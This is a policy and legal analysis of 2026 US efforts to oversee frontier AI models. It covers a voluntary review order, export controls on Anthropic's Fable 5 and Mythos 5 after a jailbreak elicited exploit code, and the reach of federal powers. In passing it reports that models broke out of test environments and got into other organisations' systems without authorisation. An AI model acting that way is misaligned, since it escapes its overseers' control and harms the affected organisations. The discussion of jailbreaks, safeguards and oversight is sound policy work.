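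The order is vaguer about small operators. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but it can only offer hospitals guidance and services. The order's only grant provision directs the White House budget office to look for existing programmes that could fund applicants developing AI tools for finding flaws. Any money would go first to toolmakers, although a small utility's main problem is often a lack of staff to install patches.

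In July, the Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in the order, including funding. The order relies on money that Congress has already appropriated, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and it leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. Officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or find that 30 days is too short to identify the risks.

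Developers can also opt out, which is probably the most serious gap. Companies with weak safeguards, or those trying to release a model before a competitor does, have the most reason to opt out, and their models may be the ones officials most need to see.

### The request to OpenAI

The first major case came before the benchmark and the framework were ready, five weeks before they were due. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, citing security concerns, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

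The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government had asked for the staggered release, which he called the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible. Altman also wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that officials approved each one. The memo is probably more accurate, because Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies in the preview.

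The preview lasted 13 days. It resembled the order's partner stage, but Altman said the government had the final say, whereas the order has the developer and the government select partners together. Different officials were also in charge. The White House's cyber and science policy offices made the request, although section 3 gives the heads of those offices only an advisory role. CAISI did the testing, although the order puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough to qualify.

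### A framework that only companies can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires officials to classify the benchmark but does not require them to keep the framework secret. When asked about this, an official said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

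Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who described the White House's 4 August briefing to Axios. They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be stored in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

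The framework exempts open-weight models, although the order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which makes early review most valuable for these models. The administration was considering whether to include them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

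It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is uncertain whether even foreign governments are eligible. This matters to America's allies because Anthropic had given NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos Preview on its own authority. If Washington helps choose the partners for the next such model, these allies cannot count on the same access.

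Critics on both sides of the regulation debate objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", Fortune reported. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally opposes such rules, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Semafor also reported concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

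The defenders of secrecy cited national security and said the framework would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is persuasive, because knowing how long a review lasts or who conducts it would not help anyone build a cyberweapon.

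### The September accord and the October task force

The administration next put the companies in charge of checking themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, is not among the signatories.

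The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- **Monitoring** of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, with measures to stop it from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
- **An independent outside auditor** or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
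- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them.

This goes further than the June order in some ways, because it covers training as well as release, and more dangers than hacking. The clause on hacking followed a series of incidents in which models broke out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

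But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the accord would rely on the board to make sure that staff dealt with the problem. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

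Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could bring some order to a system in which responsibility had been moving between offices, and Bessent's department already runs the clearinghouse. But a presidential task force has no legal power over companies beyond what its members' departments already have, so creating it did not give the government a new way to stop a model.

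### Discoveries that outlast the model

The June order and the task force both focus on models, but a model can also discover something dangerous before its release. Suppose an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. A halt order would achieve little because the developer's staff would still know about the weakness. It would be more useful for them to tell the government, keep the method secret and give banks time to replace the weak algorithm.

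Secrecy would hinder defenders, since a bank couldn't tell which of its systems to replace first without knowing which algorithm was weak. The secret also might not last, because another developer could find the same weakness and tell nobody.

Section 3 covers only access to models, so it would neither require nor request that the developer report the discovery. The clearinghouse could help coordinate the repairs, but participation is voluntary. A developer would have good reason to report the discovery to the government if it relied on the same cryptography as everyone else, but less reason if the discovery embarrassed only itself.

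### Are the requests voluntary?

Cooperation has advantages over a licensing law. It can begin before Congress agrees on a definition of a dangerous model, and it gives officials help from the people who built the model. The government's review of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. The industry also supported the order. Google's head of public affairs called it an "important step forward", and Anthropic praised it, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* argues that government should partner with innovators, not stifle them.

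The main objection is that a company may not feel able to refuse. Ball and Frazier, who favour voluntary testing, suggest that companies will cooperate partly to avoid a mandatory system. The prospect of a new law is normal political pressure that every company in the industry faces equally. OpenAI faced more specific pressure, because earlier that month the government had forced its closest competitor, Anthropic, to withdraw two models. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but it could feel that pressure without any threat from officials. Altman's remark about the best path to a wide release suggests that the company expected refusing to delay the release longer than the preview would.

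That does not prove coercion, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government and already gave some of its cyber models to vetted users first. A White House official said the company had never needed permission to release GPT-5.6. If so, OpenAI could have ignored the request, but then it is hard to explain why officials were approving its customers one at a time.

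The stronger objection to informal requests is that they are hard to review. The Biden administration's 2023 order, the best-known federal attempt to oversee advanced AI before the order of 2 June, required companies to share safety test results. Trump revoked it as too burdensome, but its terms were public. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes what replaced it as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such requests leave a company nothing to appeal against and give outsiders no way to tell whether similar models get similar treatment.

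Some of the agencies that assess a model may also want to use it, including for attacks on foreign networks. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order requires restrictions on how the government uses its early access, but those restrictions are part of the unpublished framework, so the public cannot check whether an agency with 30 days of exclusive access may do anything with the model besides test it.

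The administration could fix much of this without a new law. It could publish the framework while keeping the benchmark classified, and put each request in writing with a reason and an expiration date. Companies could still refuse, and Congress would have a record of what officials asked for and why.

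## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on whether they were legal.

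### Release, order and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

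Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Any approval was informal, because no US law required it.

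At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to send either model abroad or give access to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

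The letter left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running. An export control, which by law covers only foreign access, therefore halted domestic use as well. The threat of criminal penalties was reason enough for caution, but Reddie (2026), a policy researcher at Berkeley, suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

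Anthropic disclosed the order, and a US official then confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The letter cites its legal basis but gives no facts about what the models had done. In October, Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) still described the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated.

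### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Concern began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous this was and whether the company responded properly.

The government's account comes mostly from people speaking outside any formal process. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts Sacks's claim that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls, according to *Trump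 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026).

The government had a reason to worry about even a small failure of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only those safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. A jailbreak that completely removed the safeguards would give Fable 5 users the equivalent of Mythos 5.

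Anthropic says this jailbreak fell far short of that. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. It said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. After two more weeks of testing, it said these models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which had all found the same flaws as Fable 5. It also said that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

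If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. The results do not settle whether a more persistent user could have extended the jailbreak to harder attacks, which a cautious official would want to know. Anthropic responds that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that the jailbreak got some of these requests through without unlocking the dangerous behaviour the margin protects against.

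More than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said the kind of information the Amazon researchers had obtained was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the issue with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that assesses models.

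The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacement, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. But the government has not published a technical finding to support Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, while Anthropic has named the models that matched Fable 5's results.

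The alleged refusal is harder to judge. Sacks and Politico's sources agree that officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Whether the company was reckless to refuse depends on what officials had shown it by then and how long it had to respond, and neither side has published a record of those conversations.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get an export licence and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from selling to particular customers in China, often before it writes a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce had never used one so broadly before.

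BIS can impose a licence requirement quickly partly because it does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licences. Kessler said that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It allows BIS to require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the public record provides some basis for seeing such a risk, given what these models can reportedly do. But the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality,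 so it restricted a Canadian programmer as much as a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

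This provision suits a worldwide restriction better, because it does not depend on the risk of diversion to a short list of countries. But section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had done so, in a letter published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not.

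Section 744.22 lets BIS act at once but covers particular countries and military users, while section 4817 can apply more broadly but calls for consultation. Commerce wanted the speed of the first and the breadth of the second, but it is not clear that citing them together gives it both.

Commerce also had to treat the model as covered by export law. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter identifies no such item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put model weights on the control list, but not models as such, and the Trump administration dropped that rule. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, in a temporary category it keeps for newly identified technologies, so that every developer would know which abilities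 worry the government.

### Whether hosted access is an export

Both legal grounds apply to exports, but customers only had hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and never received the weights. Commerce therefore had to show that answering customers' prompts amounts to exporting the model.

The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the company may need a licence to export them to China.

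Rozenshtein considered three things that the order might be trying to control. Each has different consequences:

| What the order might control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Officials would have to say which outputs count and which controlled items they help people make or use |
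| Any use of the hosted model | All foreign users | Remote use of software may not be an export |

Rozenshtein found the weights the easiest to treat as controlled technology, since they are the technology itself. Controlling them would not stop a foreign hacker from using the public service, but it could shut out some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. A more ambitious argument is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it gives a foreign user information needed to develop a controlled cyberweapon. But most answers have nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, and only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

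On this basis, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, though he thought it far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's wording, reaches conclusions less favourable to the government. The letter names the two models but does not mention particular outputs, which undermines the theory that Commerce was controlling dangerous answers. The remaining question is whether giving users access to the models counts as a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

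Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can extract some of its abilities through distillation, a risk Anthropic has often warned about. But the Harvard essay counters with a parallel from ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. With much effort, an expert can reconstruct something like the source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering questions one.

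BIS's past advice also supports the sceptics. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS advised that letting someone use software through the cloud is not an export if the technology or source code is not transferred. Mayer Brown says companies across the industry have relied on these opinions.

The Harvard essay gives Anthropic a "plausible out" in a rule that exempts widely disseminated software. This argument is hard to reconcile with the main objection to the order, which is that using Fable 5 reveals nothing of the underlying model. If that is true, letting millions of people use Fable 5 has not disseminated the model either.

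Loveless, an export lawyer, defends the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export law has long covered intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it does not show that this statute grants one over a hosted service. Arguing about the details later also requires a forum for doing so.

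Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different conclusions, but both say that Commerce can probably control who handles the weights and that ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export. The order's legal basis was therefore stronger for shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers than for shutting out foreign customers, who were the people the government said it was worried about.

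### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed a bill to address the same problem. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied when foreigners used US software over the internet. For example, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted product might be able to rent access to it from a data centre.

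The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees it as evidence that legislators thought BIS needed new authority, and that Commerce had assumed a power it did not yet have. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. A bill that only one chamber has passed also does not change the law.

If it became law, the bill would remove the strongest objection to the June order, since Commerce would no longer have to describe a conversation with a model as a release of technology. But it would still apply only to foreigners, so an American criminal could keep using a dangerous model unless the company couldn't tell foreign users from American ones and blocked everyone. Wider authority over remote access also wouldn't, on its own, establish how serious a jailbreak must be before officials act.

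### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only court challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order set aside, and said it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that the field moves so fast that it could never catch up.

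Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with a contractual right to use Fable 5, sued the US, arguing that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

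Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether hosted access is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The company that receives this kind of order knows the most about it and has the clearest grounds to sue, but it also needs the government's agreement to get its product back. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and it chose to negotiate with Commerce. Customers have less to lose from suing, but they know less, and their case becomes pointless once the company and the government reach a deal.

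### How the models returned

Anthropic and the government met repeatedly after the order. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. Anthropic could give it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again. Bove reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according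 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That makes sense if the government trusts vetted users more than it trusts filters, but then it is unclear why the order covered Mythos 5 at all. The Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, whereas Anthropic had deliberately given trusted defenders a model with fewer safeguards. Officials may have worried about Glasswing's foreign members or about the underlying model that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share, but they did not explain their reasons in the June letter.

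Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to officials, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the tests, and notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It would also join the clearinghouse for software flaws and provide computing power for government research. Most of these commitments concern future models, so the terms for ending the restriction went beyond the problem that had prompted it. Much of what Anthropic promised resembles what developers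 are asked to do under the voluntary scheme.

The one change directly aimed at the jailbreak was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure applies to a single technique, so it is little guide to how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. A user can also try the same technique more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, which passes 50% at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who keeps triggering the classifier gives Anthropic a reason to investigate. This is why the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data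 for 30 days and uses several defences at once. It also concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, a government that required it could never allow a model back into use.

Perez sees the return as a rough template because it happened in stages and depended on evidence, which most laws on stopping AI systems neglect. The return did happen in stages, but its basis in evidence is less clear because Commerce did not publish the test that Anthropic had to pass. The four House members had asked in their letter what criteria would govern the return, who would decide and how long it would take. When Mythos 5 came back, Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps had satisfied the government, and Axios reported the same uncertainty.

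Anthropic has since tried to supply one missing standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much further the jailbreak takes a user than existing tools do.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
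- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, but the company's account does not rate it on the others. Anthropic says the scale is partly meant to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, and it would at least have let the company and the government argue about the same things. But the developers drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, and officials would still need to decide what score justifies a halt.

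### The cost to defenders

The order of 12 June took Mythos 5 away from the cyber defenders whom Executive Order 14409 was meant to help. All of them lost access for two weeks, including American companies that were using the model to find flaws in critical software.

Foreign defenders waited longer to regain access because the annex of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them. Officials still had a say in who got Mythos 5 after the export controls were gone. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

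The damage is hard to quantify because nobody can count the flaws that defenders would have found in those weeks. But if open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as Britain's institute estimated, the 18-day interruption used up between 8% and 15% of the defenders' lead. Defenders could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost less than that. A serious jailbreak would have justified a loss of this size, but it was a large loss for one that added nothing to what GPT-5.5 could do.

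Commerce could have reduced the disruption by exempting a list of trusted US organisations on the first day instead of waiting two weeks, since Anthropic knew who its Glasswing partners were. Commerce could also have let Anthropic's foreign engineers keep working on the model whose safeguards it wanted fixed.

### The complaint that Anthropic was singled out

Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and left GPT-5.5 on sale, although Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Cato Institute argued that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so if these abilities were the problem, other laboratories should have received letters too. The four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had measured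 every model against the same standard.

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon made people suspicious of the order. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the blacklisting that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Just Security noted that some people believed the government was targeting the company, and suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what would remove it.

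The government may have treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently because the companies behaved differently. Officials had received a specific warning about Fable 5 from a company they trusted, and they say Anthropic would not act on it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked, so no order was needed. The quick settlement also counts against a vendetta, since a government that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have left the controls in place.

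This explains why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but not why GPT-5.5 was subject to neither. If the abilities described in the Amazon report were dangerous enough to justify a worldwide halt, they were just as dangerous in a rival's product. Otherwise, the order punished Anthropic for refusing a request it had a legal right to refuse.

The episode also put pressure on other companies to volunteer. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that laboratories had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the June executive order, S&P Global reported. Because Legion's case ended without a ruling, BIS can keep making that threat without having shown that the law supports it.

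## Other existing US powers and constitutional limits

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but a president has other powers that might apply to a dangerous AI model. All predate today's frontier models and serve purposes such as supplying the military or keeping foreign spies out of American networks. The table shows what the government could do to an American company's model under each power.

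| Power | Compel early access for defenders? | Halt the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Possibly, through priority contracts | Doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No | At most for foreign users |
| Rules on information technology supply chains | No | No, though they can block some foreign models |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | No | Only by closing communications facilities in a war or threat of war |
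| CISA directives | No | Only inside civilian federal agencies |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | Only in certain government systems and contracts |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title III provides money to expand production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information from companies.

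Title I of the Defense Production Act is the government's best existing tool for compelling early access. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agency could order access to a new model for the teams that defend power grids. But Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not yet supply an unreleased model. A priority contract also leaves the developer free to sell to others, so it could release the model to the public on the same day, leaving the defenders no head start.

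Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A government lawyer might argue that, on a broad reading, this covers reserving a model for defenders and keeping it from other customers. But the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Computing power may be scarce, but a model may not be, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

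The power to demand information has been more useful so far. President Biden relied on the Act for his 2023 order on sharing safety test results. Ball and Frazier doubt that this power covers compulsory vetting, because officials normally use it to inspect a company's books and records for weak points in military supply chains. Test results are at least records, but a working model is much harder to describe that way.

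Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The administration was still using at least Title III in October, when it announced up to $150 million in funding for oil refineries under that title, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement whether Title I remained in force. When the Act lapsed for weeks in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The risk of another lapse makes the Act a poor basis for an emergency response plan.

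One provision that never expires lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. AI companies could use such an agreement to decide together which defenders should get access first, but the government cannot make them join.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The refinery funding gives this criticism some support. But presidents have mostly stretched the Act to increase production, and using it to take a product off the market would stretch it much further.

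### Emergency and communications powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which rest on IEEPA, already cover some cloud services. The government would therefore not have to argue, as it did in June, that answering a foreigner's prompt amounts to exporting technology. But IEEPA would not apply to an American company serving American customers.

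IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, an exception Congress added to protect the free exchange of ideas. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception to block Trump's emergency order against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Working attack code seems less likely to qualify than a video, but the same model also writes essays and legal briefs, which an order against the whole model would restrict too.

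The rules on information technology supply chains come from Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019. They let Commerce block technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In 2024, Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It might ban a hosted Chinese model in the same way. As the Harvard essay points out, the order targets imports and foreign adversaries, so it is of little use against Anthropic or OpenAI.

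Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one, or take them over and compensate the owners for their use. Ball and Frazier think that courts would probably reject the stretched reading needed to apply the Act to AI testing. A halt order would face a similar problem, since a data centre that runs a model is not obviously a communications facility. Closing the data centre would also shut down everything else that runs there.

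CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies quickly and on a clear legal basis. It could order the Treasury to stop using a dangerous model the same day, but it has no such authority over the Pentagon, a bank or the model's developer.

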